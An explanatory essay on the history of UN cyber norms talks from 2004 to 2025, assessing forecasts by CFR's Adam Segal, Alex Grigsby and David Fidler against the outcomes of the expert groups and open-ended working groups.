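# UN cyber norms talks and their lessons for AI rules in the work of CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program

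## The UN cyber talks up to 2015 and the CFR program that followed them

Since 2004, governments have negotiated at the United Nations over how states should behave in cyberspace, including which targets they should leave alone, what they owe one another after an attack, and how far existing international law applies. They have produced a list of voluntary norms but no treaty on state conduct. The talks began in small, closed groups of experts and now continue in a permanent forum open to every UN member.

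The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, has followed these talks through its Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. CFR's *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page lists the governance of artificial intelligence among the program's subjects, along with cyber threats to critical infrastructure. Adam Segal, a specialist on China and technology policy, directs the program. According to CFR's *Adam Segal* page, he earlier worked in arms control analysis, and from April 2023 to June 2024 he was at the State Department, where he led the drafting of the US international cyberspace strategy. He has therefore helped to make American cyber diplomacy as well as assess it. Much of the program's commentary appears on its blog, Net Politics, which publishes posts by staff, other CFR fellows and guests. CFR takes no institutional positions, and the authors express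 their own views.

### How an expert group works

Until 2018 the talks ran through a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). The Secretary-General sets up each group at the General Assembly's request, with members spread fairly across regions. According to *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), the five permanent members of the Security Council always have seats, the UN's disarmament office picks the other states from a roster of candidates, and each state names its own expert, usually a diplomat or security official. The first three cyber groups had 15 members and the fourth had 20. They met behind closed doors and published no summaries of their meetings.

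GGEs work by consensus, as ICT4Peace, a foundation that follows the talks, noted about the fourth group (ICT4Peace, 2015). A text passes only if no participating state objects, so one expert out of twenty can block it. This gives drafters a strong reason to choose wording that each government can interpret in its own way.

Even a successful report does not bind states. The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017) points out that the experts are technically advisers to the Secretary-General, not fully empowered negotiators. Their report is a set of recommendations, which the General Assembly may then endorse. In December 2015, the Assembly unanimously called on member states "to be guided by" that year's report, according to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from UNODA, the UN disarmament office. This gave the report political weight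 without requiring any state to ratify it.

### A voluntary norm and a binding rule

The political scientist Martha Finnemore, writing in 2017 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used a standard definition of a norm, "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". A government cannot create a norm by announcing it, because others have to share the expectation. States may follow a norm they dislike to keep their standing in the group.

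The best-known cyber norm concerns critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids that provide services to the public. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends that a state "should not" conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages it. Suppose a government's hackers cut the power to a foreign city. Other states can shame that government for falling short of what they all expect, but the norm itself gives them no legal claim. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force, is binding. If the blackout is grave enough to count as force, the government has broken the law and bears legal responsibility for it.

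The norm covers only activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", and the experts added that norms are not meant to prohibit anything otherwise lawful. Taken literally, this means states promised only not to do to power grids what the law already forbade. The norm does add a named target and a common standard for complaints.

### Russia's treaty and the first failure

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998. Maurer (2011), in a history of the early talks, traces the first resolution to a letter that September from the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. It mentioned the military potential of information technology and invited states to send in their views on definitions and on "international principles". Cristiano and Broeders (2020), in *Cyber Norms and the United Nations*, describe this mild text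 as an opening move towards a treaty by a government that then feared "information weapons" above all.

Russia's motives were partly military. It wanted to constrain the United States in a technology where Russia itself was far behind, according to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank. Russia also wanted to control information. Its doctrine treats the content of mass media as a security matter, so a treaty on "information security" could cover speech as well as malware. China was quiet at first but later argued for new law and became the main opponent of the view that existing norms were enough, as Maurer and Healey (2016) recount. Western influence over the rules was another grievance. The scholar André Barrinha told Tech Monitor that Russia, among others, sees current practice in cyberspace as shaped by the West.

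American officials thought a broad treaty would be unverifiable and saw it as an attempt to limit American capabilities. They and European governments also suspected that it would give censorship legal cover. American officials came to argue, too, that a treaty was unnecessary because the law governing conventional weapons should also govern cyber operations. Finnemore adds a practical reason for preferring political agreements on norms, which need no Senate ratification and are easier to revise if they turn out badly. Barrinha reports that sceptics thought Washington wanted leeway for its own operations. In a 2010 book quoted by Maurer, Richard Clarke, a former White House official who had himself rejected the Russian proposal, wrote that the United States was "almost single-handedly" blocking cyber arms control. The dispute was hard to settle by argument because each side's principles matched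 its interests.

The first GGE met from July 2004 to July 2005 under a Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh. The Secretary-General's note on the result, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2005), mostly lists meetings and members, and attributes the lack of a report to "the complexity of the issues involved". UNODA's fact sheet *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2015) reports that the experts disagreed over how much to stress the threat from states' own military use of information and communications technology. They also disagreed over whether to discuss only infrastructure or also content, in particular a claim that states should control information crossing their borders on national security grounds.

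Later accounts give different reasons for the failure. RUSI attributes it to US opposition, while Samuel (2025), in *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, cites disagreement among the permanent members and a general lack of interest. A.A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation, said the main obstacle was the question of whether existing international law was sufficient. These accounts are compatible, since they all involve the dispute over the treaty.

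Relations then worsened. In October 2005 the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and it kept voting no until 2008. Russia responded by recruiting co-sponsors, including China. The Obama administration changed course. In 2010 a second GGE agreed on a short report, and the United States co-sponsored the Russian resolution for the first time. By then the sponsors had dropped the request for definitions and replaced "international principles" with the vaguer "international concepts", so the text pointed less clearly towards a treaty.

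Russia and China had not given up the larger aim, and in 2011, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they circulated a draft code of conduct for information security. Segal was an early critic of the code. Maurer reports two of his objections: that its language on each country's "independent control" of its technology was hard to reconcile with internet freedom, and that it put governments in charge of a network that companies and civil society had largely run.

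### The 2013 finding

The third GGE reached the result that American diplomats wanted. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), experts from 15 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. Whereas a voluntary norm would have set a new expectation, this statement recognised that binding rules already covered the field, which weakened the case for a treaty to fill a legal vacuum.

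The other side also made gains. The report's next paragraph affirms states' sovereignty over cyber infrastructure on their territory, and the experts took formal note of the code of conduct. Segal (2017) writes in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock* that Beijing began to retreat from the finding almost at once. Chinese officials continued to cite the Charter and sovereignty but left out the rest of international law.

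### Net Politics in April 2015

A fourth GGE, with 20 members and a Brazilian chairman, held its third session in New York from 13 to 17 April 2015. Net Politics ran a series that week, and Segal (2015) introduced it in *The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Cybersecurity* as a guide to what the negotiators would probably discuss. The three posts that followed share a main title.

The first was by a guest, Camino Kavanagh, then a doctoral candidate at King's College London. *The UN GGE on Cybersecurity* (Kavanagh, 2015) discussed capacity building, the transfer of skills and good practice to developing countries. She wrote that some people may have seen the 2013 report's section on capacity building as a "throw-away" included to secure agreement on other parts. She thought it deserved more attention because the next billion internet users would come from the developing world.

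David Fidler wrote the second. He was an outside fellow, not program staff; the author note to his later article *US Election Hacks, Cybersecurity, and International Law* lists him as a law professor at Indiana University and an adjunct senior fellow at CFR. In CFR's *The UN GGE on Cybersecurity* (2015), he argued that people had made too much of the 2013 finding, because international law did not prohibit espionage, which was among the most important things states did in cyberspace. He saw little sign that the rules that did exist restrained anyone, and he cited Russian operations in Ukraine, North Korea's attack on Sony, and American silence about the operations Edward Snowden had exposed. He expected the new group to reach at most a superficial consensus that cyber activities "might, in unspecified situations" violate familiar principles, which he wrote would merely restate the 2013 finding.

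The third post, *The UN GGE on Cybersecurity* (Grigsby, 2015), was about the UN's proper role. Alex Grigsby, the program's assistant director, considered the GGE model useful but unsustainable. The General Assembly had to renew the mandate each time, which exposed it to budget pressure and deals on unrelated matters. Membership also rotated, so a country could spend a year building expertise and then hand its seat to a newcomer that had only three or four weeks of meetings to catch up.

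The obvious alternatives did not appeal to Grigsby. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva, had with few exceptions failed to agree on a work plan since 1996. A standing committee like the one for outer space would cost money, and such committees often exist to oversee a treaty. Cyberspace had no treaty, and Grigsby did not want one. He suggested turning the GGE into a standing working group of the First Committee that any interested member state could join. The General Assembly created an open group roughly like this in 2018, though not as a replacement for the GGE.

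Grigsby thought a trade was possible in that session. Middle-income and developing countries might want a new body, which the United States would probably resist unless it got consensus in return on three norms it was promoting. Under these norms, states would leave computer emergency response teams alone, not knowingly damage critical infrastructure, and not impede requests for help from states investigating attacks. He still doubted that the group would clarify the UN's role.

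### The eleven norms

The group reached consensus on 26 June 2015. Its report contains eleven norms, lettered (a) to (k), which fall into four rough groups.

| What states should do | Norms in the 2015 report |
|---|---|
| Refrain from certain attacks | (f) do not damage critical infrastructure; (k) do not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use one's own for attacks |
| Police their territory and help others | (a) cooperate on security measures; (c) do not knowingly let others use one's territory for wrongful acts; (d) exchange information and prosecute criminal and terrorist use; (h) respond to appropriate requests for help |
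| Make systems and products safer | (g) protect one's own critical infrastructure; (i) safeguard supply chains; (j) encourage the reporting of software flaws |
| Act with care and respect rights | (b) weigh all relevant information after an incident; (e) respect human rights, including privacy and free expression |

Only the first row restricts what a state's own hackers may attack. Most of the rest is closer to routine good practice, and the experts conceded that developing countries might need to build capacity before they could follow it.

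In 2017, Segal credited American promotion with four of the norms. Two are that states should not target one another's critical infrastructure or emergency response teams. The third is that states should help when a foreign government investigates a cyberattack, and the fourth is that they are "responsible for actions that originate from their territory". The first two closely match norms (f) and (k). The third is a looser match, since norm (h) concerns help for a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and under norm (d) states need only consider cooperating against crime. His fourth goes beyond the text. Under norm (c), states should not *knowingly* allow wrongful acts from their territory, and elsewhere in the report the experts warned that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

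The April posts were mostly accurate about this outcome. Washington got the substance of the three norms on Grigsby's list, and the UN created no new body. The experts again recommended "regular institutional dialogue", along with another GGE in 2016. Because the talks were closed, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone traded one thing for another. Fidler's prediction was also close. The section on law lists sovereignty, non-intervention and the ban on force but has little on how any of them would apply to a particular operation.

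Grigsby reviewed the full text that September. In *The 2015 GGE Report*, Grigsby (2015) argued that the norm on critical infrastructure clarified little because states define the term so differently and so broadly. The United States counted sixteen critical sectors and Germany nine, and the American list was broad enough to include film studios, which made the Sony hack arguably an attack on critical infrastructure.

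Grigsby found three other passages more significant. The first mentions the law-of-armed-conflict principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. China had blocked any such reference in 2013, so an endorsement would have been a considerable shift. But the experts only "note" the principles "where applicable", and Grigsby could not tell whether they had agreed that the principles apply. The second passage, which Russia inserted at the last minute, says that states should substantiate public accusations. He thought it might force Washington to show more evidence when it named a culprit. The third, the norm on answering requests for help, is less banal than it sounds, because many national contact points in an existing crime-fighting network did not answer the phone.

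Grigsby credited the report with small but genuine steps, but said it was "not really" the breakthrough the press had called it. He also expected each side to claim victory. Krutskikh, now Russia's expert in the group, was already doing so by presenting the voluntary norms as a step towards new international law, which Washington had been trying to avoid since 1998.

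## 2017 and 2018: the talks break down and split in two

In December 2015, the General Assembly endorsed the fourth GGE's report and asked for a fifth group to study, among other things, how international law applies to states' use of information technology. The fourth group had received a similar instruction and had mostly responded by listing principles, and governments now hoped for more. Tikk and Kerttunen (2018) report in *Parabasis* that at least 60 countries competed for the 20 seats not reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council. Eneken Tikk attended as an adviser to the Estonian expert, and Mika Kerttunen as an adviser to the Finnish one.

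The 25 experts met for four week-long sessions between August 2016 and June 2017 under a German chairman, Karsten Geier. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017), they were still considering drafts on the last day of the last session and reached no consensus on a final report.

### The dispute over self-defence and countermeasures

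The experts disagreed over three proposed additions to the legal principles of 2015. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, identifies them as the right of self-defence, the right to take countermeasures, and international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought.

Self-defence and countermeasures are both ways a state may respond to an attack, but they apply to different levels of harm. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself, by force if necessary, against an "armed attack", and very few cyber operations are grave enough to qualify. For lesser wrongs, a state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed in order to make the offender stop. Suppose one government's hackers break into another's servers and keep altering its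 records. The victim could not respond with missiles, but if the intrusion was unlawful, it could hack back to end it. Schmitt and Vihul point out that a state that retaliates against the wrong country has itself broken the law, even if its mistake was reasonable.

The American expert, Michele Markoff, wanted clear statements on all three subjects. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she argued that binding law lowers the risk of conflict because it lets states predict how others may respond. She said a report that left out the lawful responses would not deter attackers or remind victims that the law limits their retaliation too. Some participants had replied that it was too early to settle such matters, and that discussing them clashed with the group's message about resolving disputes peacefully.

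Cuba put the objection more strongly. Its representative complained that some states wanted to "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations", and feared a "Law of the Jungle" in which the most powerful would always win (Henriksen, 2019, *The end of the road for the UN GGE process*). Schmitt and Vihul thought the objection made little legal sense, since humanitarian law restrains the fighting in a war without making the war legitimate. But they saw a practical motive for it. A country that cannot trace an attack to its source will find it hard to use self-defence or countermeasures, so these rights would mostly serve states with better intelligence.

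The American position also had a weakness. James Lewis, an American cyber policy analyst, argued in The Cipher Brief that the group did not need to endorse self-defence again, because the Charter already binds Russia and China and the United States does not need a GGE's agreement to use Article 51. He concluded that the desire for a detailed agreement on the law had doomed the negotiations. His argument is less persuasive for countermeasures because, as he notes, the UN articles that set out the rules on them are still a draft, so a GGE statement would have added something.

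### Segal's post of June 2017

Segal published his account on 29 June 2017, six days after the final session, and began with recent cyberattacks. The WannaCry ransomware had spread to 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and the suspects were a group with apparent ties to North Korea. Russian hackers were accused of breaking into the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, and suspected of causing two blackouts in Ukraine. NotPetya, which had struck that same week, looked like ransomware but seemed designed to destroy. Segal reported the early suspicion that Moscow was responsible but called it highly speculative.

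Despite the attacks, Segal found some progress. China and Canada had just agreed not to conduct cyber espionage against each other for commercial gain, and he listed similar Chinese agreements with the United States, Britain, Australia, the G-7 (which does not include China) and the G-20. These pledges cover only the theft of secrets for commercial advantage, so governments that make them remain free to spy for political or military reasons.

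Segal relied on Markoff's statement for his account of the talks, but he changed it slightly. He wrote that the other participants argued that deliberating on the law would itself be destabilising. Markoff had used "destabilizing" for the opposite danger, a report that failed to take a clear position on the law. She said her opponents had claimed that the discussion was premature and sent the wrong message.

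Markoff named no countries. Segal wrote that it was "safe to assume" China and Russia were among the obstructors, basing this on their record and interests. China had tried in 2015 to remove every reference to international law from that year's report. After the hack of the Democratic National Committee, Russia was unlikely to support a discussion of countermeasures that might cover American reprisals. Segal's inference is reasonable, but his post contains no evidence of what either country's expert said during the talks.

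Other writers reached the same conclusion, at first cautiously. Schmitt and Vihul wrote that Russia and China had "reportedly" rejected the text, and Henriksen that they had "apparently" done so. A later Just Security article, *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*, states outright that Russia, China, Cuba and several other countries objected to the term "international humanitarian law". Segal's inference has therefore held up fairly well. More surprisingly, his post never mentions Cuba, the only country Schmitt and Vihul could find that had publicly explained its objection to self-defence.

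### Adversaries first or like-minded states first

Segal thought the UN process had probably reached a dead end, and he described a debate inside the US government about what to do instead. One camp wanted to build norms with adversaries first, because they were the states most likely to challenge American interests. The other wanted to start with a coalition of states that already accepted the norms. The State Department's cyber coordinator called these states the "good guys." Such a coalition could respond to attacks together and might deter them.

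Segal did not say which camp he favoured. He reported that Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, seemed to lean towards the coalition. *The UN GGE is dead*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, quotes Bossert as promising to work with "smaller groups of likeminded partners" to call out bad behaviour and penalise those responsible. But he also promised bilateral agreements "when needed", which left room for deals with rivals.

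Adversaries are the states whose restraint matters most, but they will agree only to rules they can tolerate. Friendly governments agree sooner, though their agreement alone does little to restrain anyone else.

The espionage pledges are the best evidence for talking to adversaries. Maurer and Taylor (2018), in *Outlook on International Cyber Norms*, called the 2015 US-China deal on intellectual property theft the most effective commitment to date, and cited multiple reports that it had helped reduce malicious activity between the two countries. In their view, narrow deals of this kind let opponents agree on something specific without first settling their philosophical differences over how to govern cyberspace. But because the deal was so narrow, it is little evidence of whether two militaries could agree on when one may retaliate against the other.

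Lewis made the fullest case for a like-minded group. He wanted perhaps a dozen countries to start it, with a small secretariat and a rotating chair, and commit to penalizing breaches of the 2013 and 2015 norms. Others could join later. He expected trouble over attribution, because few countries can match America's ability to identify an attacker, some partners would not take Washington's word, and Washington would not want to reveal its sources. Smaller members might also fear being dragged into a contest with a powerful opponent. Lewis wanted talks at the UN and with individual opponents to continue alongside the group.

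### How 95 percent agreement produced no report

Six months after the collapse, Grigsby (2017), in *The Year in Review*, described two circulating explanations for it without choosing between them. According to one, the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the report and were close to a deal when Cuba refused to compromise at the last moment. According to the other, the talks were bound to fail because China, Russia and the United States saw conflict in cyberspace so differently.

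Under a consensus rule, experts can agree on 95 percent of a report and still fail to adopt it. In a 40-paragraph draft, for example, that would mean all 25 experts accept 38 paragraphs. If they could decide by majority vote or publish only the agreed paragraphs, most of their work would survive. But they must adopt the report as a whole, so a single expert who rejects the remaining two paragraphs can block the other 38. Deleting those two would save the report only if nobody insisted on keeping them.

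In 2017 the United States insisted on a clear position on international law. Markoff said the final draft dealt insufficiently with the subject and that releasing a report without such a position would be troubling. Cuba and others rejected a report that said too much about the law, and either side could block the version the other wanted.

Sukumar (2017), in *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, traces the failure to paragraph 34 of the draft, on how international law applies. Two negotiators confirmed to him some of what the experts had agreed on before the deadlock: the meaning of "knowingly" in the 2015 norm on wrongful acts from a state's territory, steps against the spread of malicious tools, and stopping private companies from carrying out offensive operations against third parties. These agreements were lost when the report failed. Sukumar blamed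 both sides and thought that practical norms like these would have done more good than another endorsement of legal principles.

But the share of the text that was agreed is a poor guide to how close the parties were. The disputed 5 percent included how the law applies, a question that the General Assembly had expressly put to the group and on which the group's most powerful members disagreed.

Tikk and Kerttunen's account from inside the talks fits the second explanation better. They found no single decisive point of failure, but they described a real disagreement over how to read the Charter. China and Russia treated its ban on force as absolute in cyberspace, so any mention of self-defence seemed to them to legitimise cyber conflict. The Western reading was that a victim may respond once someone breaks the ban. Tikk and Kerttunen considered this legally sound but "tainted" by the interest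 that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had in running cyber operations themselves. The group had also grown from 15 members to 25, so every compromise had to satisfy more governments. The experts had never properly distinguished between norms, rules and principles. And because the section on law took priority, disagreement there blocked progress on the other sections.

This account supports Segal on where the main division lay, but it makes his version look one-sided. He based his description of the dispute on the American expert's statement and treated the Russian and Chinese objections mostly as obstruction. Tikk and Kerttunen present those objections as a consistent, if self-serving, legal position, and are equally suspicious of the West.

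They also list Segal's post among several commentaries that they think wrongly read the outcome as a failure or collapse. They argue that a group that produces no report can be as rewarding as one that does, because it shows where governments really stand and how fragile the earlier agreements were. This argument is hard to reconcile with Sukumar's account of the agreements that were lost. They also had a reason to play down the damage, since they worried that talk of collapse would discourage governments from carrying out the earlier recommendations. But they judged better than Segal whether the process was over, predicting that a new group would probably meet in 2019.

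### Two resolutions in November 2018

Grigsby's review also went through the proposals for a successor, and he liked none of them:

- India and Switzerland had suggested a General Assembly committee on cyberspace, modelled on the one for outer space. That committee had produced at least four treaties, which was enough to put Washington off.
- Brazil had suggested a new legal framework that would ban the first offensive use of cyber operations and the deliberate planting of flaws in supply chains. Grigsby expected the United States to resist this too, along with an updated Russian treaty.
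- Several states wanted an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a negotiating body that any UN member could join. Grigsby, who had proposed something similar in 2015, now thought it would make the discussion unmanageable.

He predicted that the United States would return to the UN, if only to stop these ideas. He saw a good chance that it would agree with Russia and a select few others to start new GGE talks the following autumn, and he expected them to try to keep out as many potential spoilers as they could. He wrote that the GGE, though a poor model, might still be better than the alternatives.

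The following autumn brought a new GGE, but Russia and the United States did not agree on it. Each put its own resolution to the First Committee, which approved both. Grigsby recounts in *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms* that an earlier Russian draft had also called for a GGE before Moscow switched to an OEWG. The vote counts below are from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups*, and the reporting dates are from CADE's *UN General Assembly decides to continue GGE and establish an open-ended group*.

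| | Russian resolution | American resolution |
|---|---|---|
| New body | An OEWG | A sixth GGE |
| Members | Any UN member state | A small group of experts, who would consult all states at two meetings |
| Main tasks | Develop the existing norms, identify new ones and study regular dialogue at the UN | Study how international law applies and how to promote compliance with existing norms |
| Report due | Autumn 2020 | Autumn 2021 |
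| Committee vote | 109 for, 45 against, 16 abstentions | 139 for, 11 against, 18 abstentions |

The full General Assembly adopted the Russian text on 5 December by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions of the 73rd session*.

Russia presented its proposal as the democratic one, called the GGE an "exclusive club", and cited the failure of 2017 as proof that the old model no longer worked. Grigsby observed that Russia had left out its own significant role in blocking that year's report, stating as fact what Segal had only inferred. To win votes, Russia had removed wording from the code of conduct it had drafted with China. The United States objected that the remaining text quoted selectively from earlier GGE reports and included a phrase from a 1981 resolution about a state's "duty" to abstain from "hostile propaganda". The European Union warned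 that the text's stress on sovereignty could help governments control what their citizens read online.

Many governments voted for both resolutions. The committee's totals show that at least 55 of the UN's 193 members must have done so, and the real number was probably higher because only about 170 voted each time. Indonesia and Malaysia said the two groups could complement each other. Cuba, by contrast, backed the OEWG as a route to a binding treaty, while Egypt voted against the new GGE and complained about its estimated cost of $1.3 million.

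Grigsby was "not so optimistic" about running two groups at once. Only countries with large missions in New York would have the staff to follow both. Governments could also go forum shopping, taking each issue to whichever group was more likely to give them the answer they wanted. The Russian resolution kept the consensus rule, so every UN member would now be able to block agreement, as only the 25 experts could in 2017. He expected agreement among 193 states to be far harder to reach, though the OEWG later managed it.

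## 2019 to 2026: agreement among all members, with few new rules

Both groups that the General Assembly created in 2018 reached consensus in the spring of 2021. A second OEWG also ended in agreement, in July 2025, and its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first working session a year later. During this period, the talks produced no binding rule and added nothing to the eleven norms of 2015.

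### How every member came to agree in 2021

An OEWG differs from a GGE mainly in who may attend and observe. Every UN member had a right to a seat in the new group. Non-governmental organisations could observe, but a single state's objection could exclude any without standing UN accreditation. Gold's guest post for Net Politics, *Unexpectedly, All UN Countries Agreed on a Cybersecurity Report. So What?*, reports that about 150 countries and observers took part, making more than 110 hours of statements on the record.

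*The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace* (Basu, Poetranto and Lau, 2021) describes a disagreement among governments about what the new group was for. Russia argued that a body open to everyone should have the power to rewrite existing norms. The United States and its allies replied that new binding obligations were well beyond the group's mandate. India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the countries that mostly stayed out of the argument.

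The OEWG, with support from UNODA, adopted its report on 12 March 2021, eight months late because of the pandemic. Its Swiss chairman, Jürg Lauber, avoided the all-or-nothing outcome of 2017 by using two documents. The agreed report contains only what no state would block. Lauber put much of the remaining discussion into a Chair's Summary, which he issued on his own responsibility and no government had to approve.

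| Subject | Agreed report | Chair's Summary |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | No mention | It reduces harm to civilians and does not legitimise conflict, but how it applies needs more study |
| Self-defence | No mention | Some states want to clarify which cyber operations would justify it |
| Binding obligations | An example of proposals that not all states accepted | Some states want a binding framework, while others think existing law and voluntary norms are enough |
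| Public accusations | No mention | States should substantiate them |
| Software flaws | States should encourage responsible reporting | Concern about stockpiling them |

To reach agreement, Washington also had to relax the terms that Markoff had set in 2017. Gold reports that the United States criticised but accepted the removal of humanitarian law from the text, a weaker emphasis on human rights and the reference to possible binding obligations. Markoff insisted on reaffirming the 2015 norms and had the phrase "states agreed" struck from the start of each clause. Iran did not use its veto, but it "disassociated" itself from the report, an uncommon step that gives it some basis for claiming that the conclusions do not apply to it.

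Some of the content was new to the UN talks. Governments named medical facilities, finance, energy, water, transport and sanitation as examples of critical infrastructure, and expressed concern about attacks on elections and on the general availability of the internet. This only partly answers Grigsby's complaint that the term "critical infrastructure" is vague, because each government keeps the right to decide what counts.

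Gold thought the report was valuable mainly because it repeated the 2015 norms with every country taking part, which gave victims a firmer basis for responding together to violations. That is a modest gain, since the General Assembly had already endorsed those norms unanimously in 2015. Basu and colleagues were harsher, objecting that the report had nothing on holding states accountable and recalling that Russia-linked hackers had cut power in Ukraine only months after the 2015 agreement. The report does say that norms let the international community "assess the activities of States", but it sets up no procedure for doing so.

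### The experts' report of May 2021

The sixth GGE, chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota and made up of experts from 25 states, reached consensus on 28 May. A Just Security article called the consensus especially noteworthy because China, Russia and the Western permanent members of the Security Council all took part.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) added a "layer of understanding" to the existing norms. Norm (b), for example, had only called for states to consider all relevant information after an incident. The new guidance lists what a victim state might weigh: the technical features of the attack, its scale and impact, its bearing on international peace, and the results of consultations with the other states concerned. If a cyberattack took a country's hospitals offline, its government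 would therefore be expected to talk to the suspected state as well as study the malware.

This group's mandate also provided for a compendium, separate from the consensus text, in which participating experts could set out their national positions on how international law applies. On binding rules, the experts noted only "the possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate". Russia could cite that phrase as an opening for a treaty, and the United States conceded very little by accepting it.

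Gold predicted that the OEWG's success would almost certainly end the GGE format, and governments have not convened another cyber GGE since. He also expected a "Programme of Action", proposed by France and Egypt and supported by Washington, to replace the GGE while a second OEWG ran alongside it. Instead, governments kept the OEWG as the main forum and then moved to the Global Mechanism.

### The second working group, 2021 to 2025

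The General Assembly created the second OEWG before the first one finished. The new group held its third session in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *The Rocky Road to Cyber Norms at the United Nations*, a guest post for CFR that year, Louise Marie Hurel called the deepening split between Western countries and Russia and China the group's biggest challenge. She wrote that governments were blocking outside organisations from meetings and avoiding detailed discussion, and warned that this could undermine efforts to put the norms into practice if it continued.

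The group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after eleven sessions. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, governments reaffirmed the eleven voluntary norms and repeated that they could develop more. The main new result was the permanent forum. Governments also gave capacity building a central place in the UN's cyber work.

James Lewis, who in 2017 had argued for a group of like-minded states, reviewed the outcome for RUSI in 2026. The report left out two proposed norms, one on access to information technology and one on countermeasures. The countermeasures norm touched on a dispute that had helped cause the 2017 talks to fail. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean called the consensus a significant breakthrough but found "meaningful language watered down", particularly on putting the norms into practice.

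Hurel's warning was therefore partly right. The split did not prevent a final report, but states made little progress on implementation. The chairman drew up a voluntary checklist of practical actions, which Lewis thought set a very low bar, with items such as acknowledging receipt of a message. Even acknowledging messages might be an improvement, since Grigsby had complained in 2015 that national contact points did not answer the phone.

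### The program's forecasts against the record

Governments have adopted three consensus reports since 2017, two of them in groups open to all UN members. Segal thought in 2017 that the UN process had probably reached a dead end, and Grigsby thought an open group would be unmanageable. Both were wrong about whether the talks would survive and produce agreement.

Grigsby worried about giving every member a veto, but he did not account for the ways diplomats could avoid using it. They could move a disputed point into a chairman's summary, or disassociate themselves from a text but let it pass, as Iran did.

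A possible defence of Grigsby is that the groups agreed because they avoided the hard questions, as Lewis argues in detail. Lewis considers crime, espionage and warfare the major problems of cybersecurity, and finds that the UN groups addressed none of them properly. Another UN office handles crime, which has its own binding convention. UN negotiators routinely exclude espionage, and they discussed offensive operations only in general terms. This made agreement possible but limited what it could achieve. Some Western powers did not mind the impasse over the law of armed conflict, because it left them freer to act.

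Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, doubts the value of even what governments agreed on. He describes the eleven norms as "perfunctory, self-evident truths" and sees little beyond embarrassment to hold states to them. He says cybercrime and the planting of malware in other countries' infrastructure have both grown since 2015. He also thinks governments are divided internally, because diplomats negotiate norms while military and intelligence agencies protect their freedom to operate. He expects more from bilateral, regional and other small forums.

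This evidence supports Grigsby's doubts about what an open group could accomplish, but it does not show that size was the cause. Lewis's criticism applies equally to the small GGEs, which left out the same subjects, and the GGE that broke down over international law in 2017 had only 25 members. Lewis does think wide participation makes matters worse, because states with advanced capabilities will not discuss them in front of outsiders, but he puts more weight on the lack of urgency. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of arms control, and no cyberattack has had a comparable effect.

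Grigsby's 2015 proposal for a standing group was closer to what happened than his later pessimism. Governments created a similar group ten years later. Fidler's scepticism, also from 2015, remains justified because the UN talks still offer nothing on espionage.

In 2017, Segal cited the US-China deal on commercial espionage as an example of progress, but that example now looks weaker. Lewis writes that the deal collapsed after a few months, when Chinese hackers resumed their thefts without American objection. It failed partly because Beijing considered stealing technology to build its industry a matter of national security. If Lewis is right about the timing, the deal had already failed when Segal cited it and when Maurer and Taylor praised it a year later.

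### What the 2022 task force recommended

In 2017 Segal did not say whether he would start with adversaries or with like-minded states. He was later project director of a CFR task force chaired by Nathaniel Fick and Jami Miscik. Its 2022 report, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, recommended starting with a coalition and approaching adversaries on one narrow subject. The task force made these recommendations jointly, so they are only indirect evidence of Segal's own view.

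The task force had little faith in norms, which it called "difficult to perpetuate and easily abandoned", but it still wanted Washington and its partners to declare some. The United States would promise not to carry out destructive attacks on election infrastructure or the international financial system. The election norm would protect voter registration, voting machines, vote counting and the announcement of results, and the financial norm would protect the integrity of banks' data and the availability of critical systems. The task force hoped that naming these targets in advance would help partners respond quickly to a violation. It also advised them to build backups, since norms put only "a weak limit" on what states do.

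The pledge of restraint would apply only to operations serious enough to count as a use of force or an armed attack. Below that threshold, the United States would go on disrupting its opponents' operations, so the pledge would have left most American activity unchanged.

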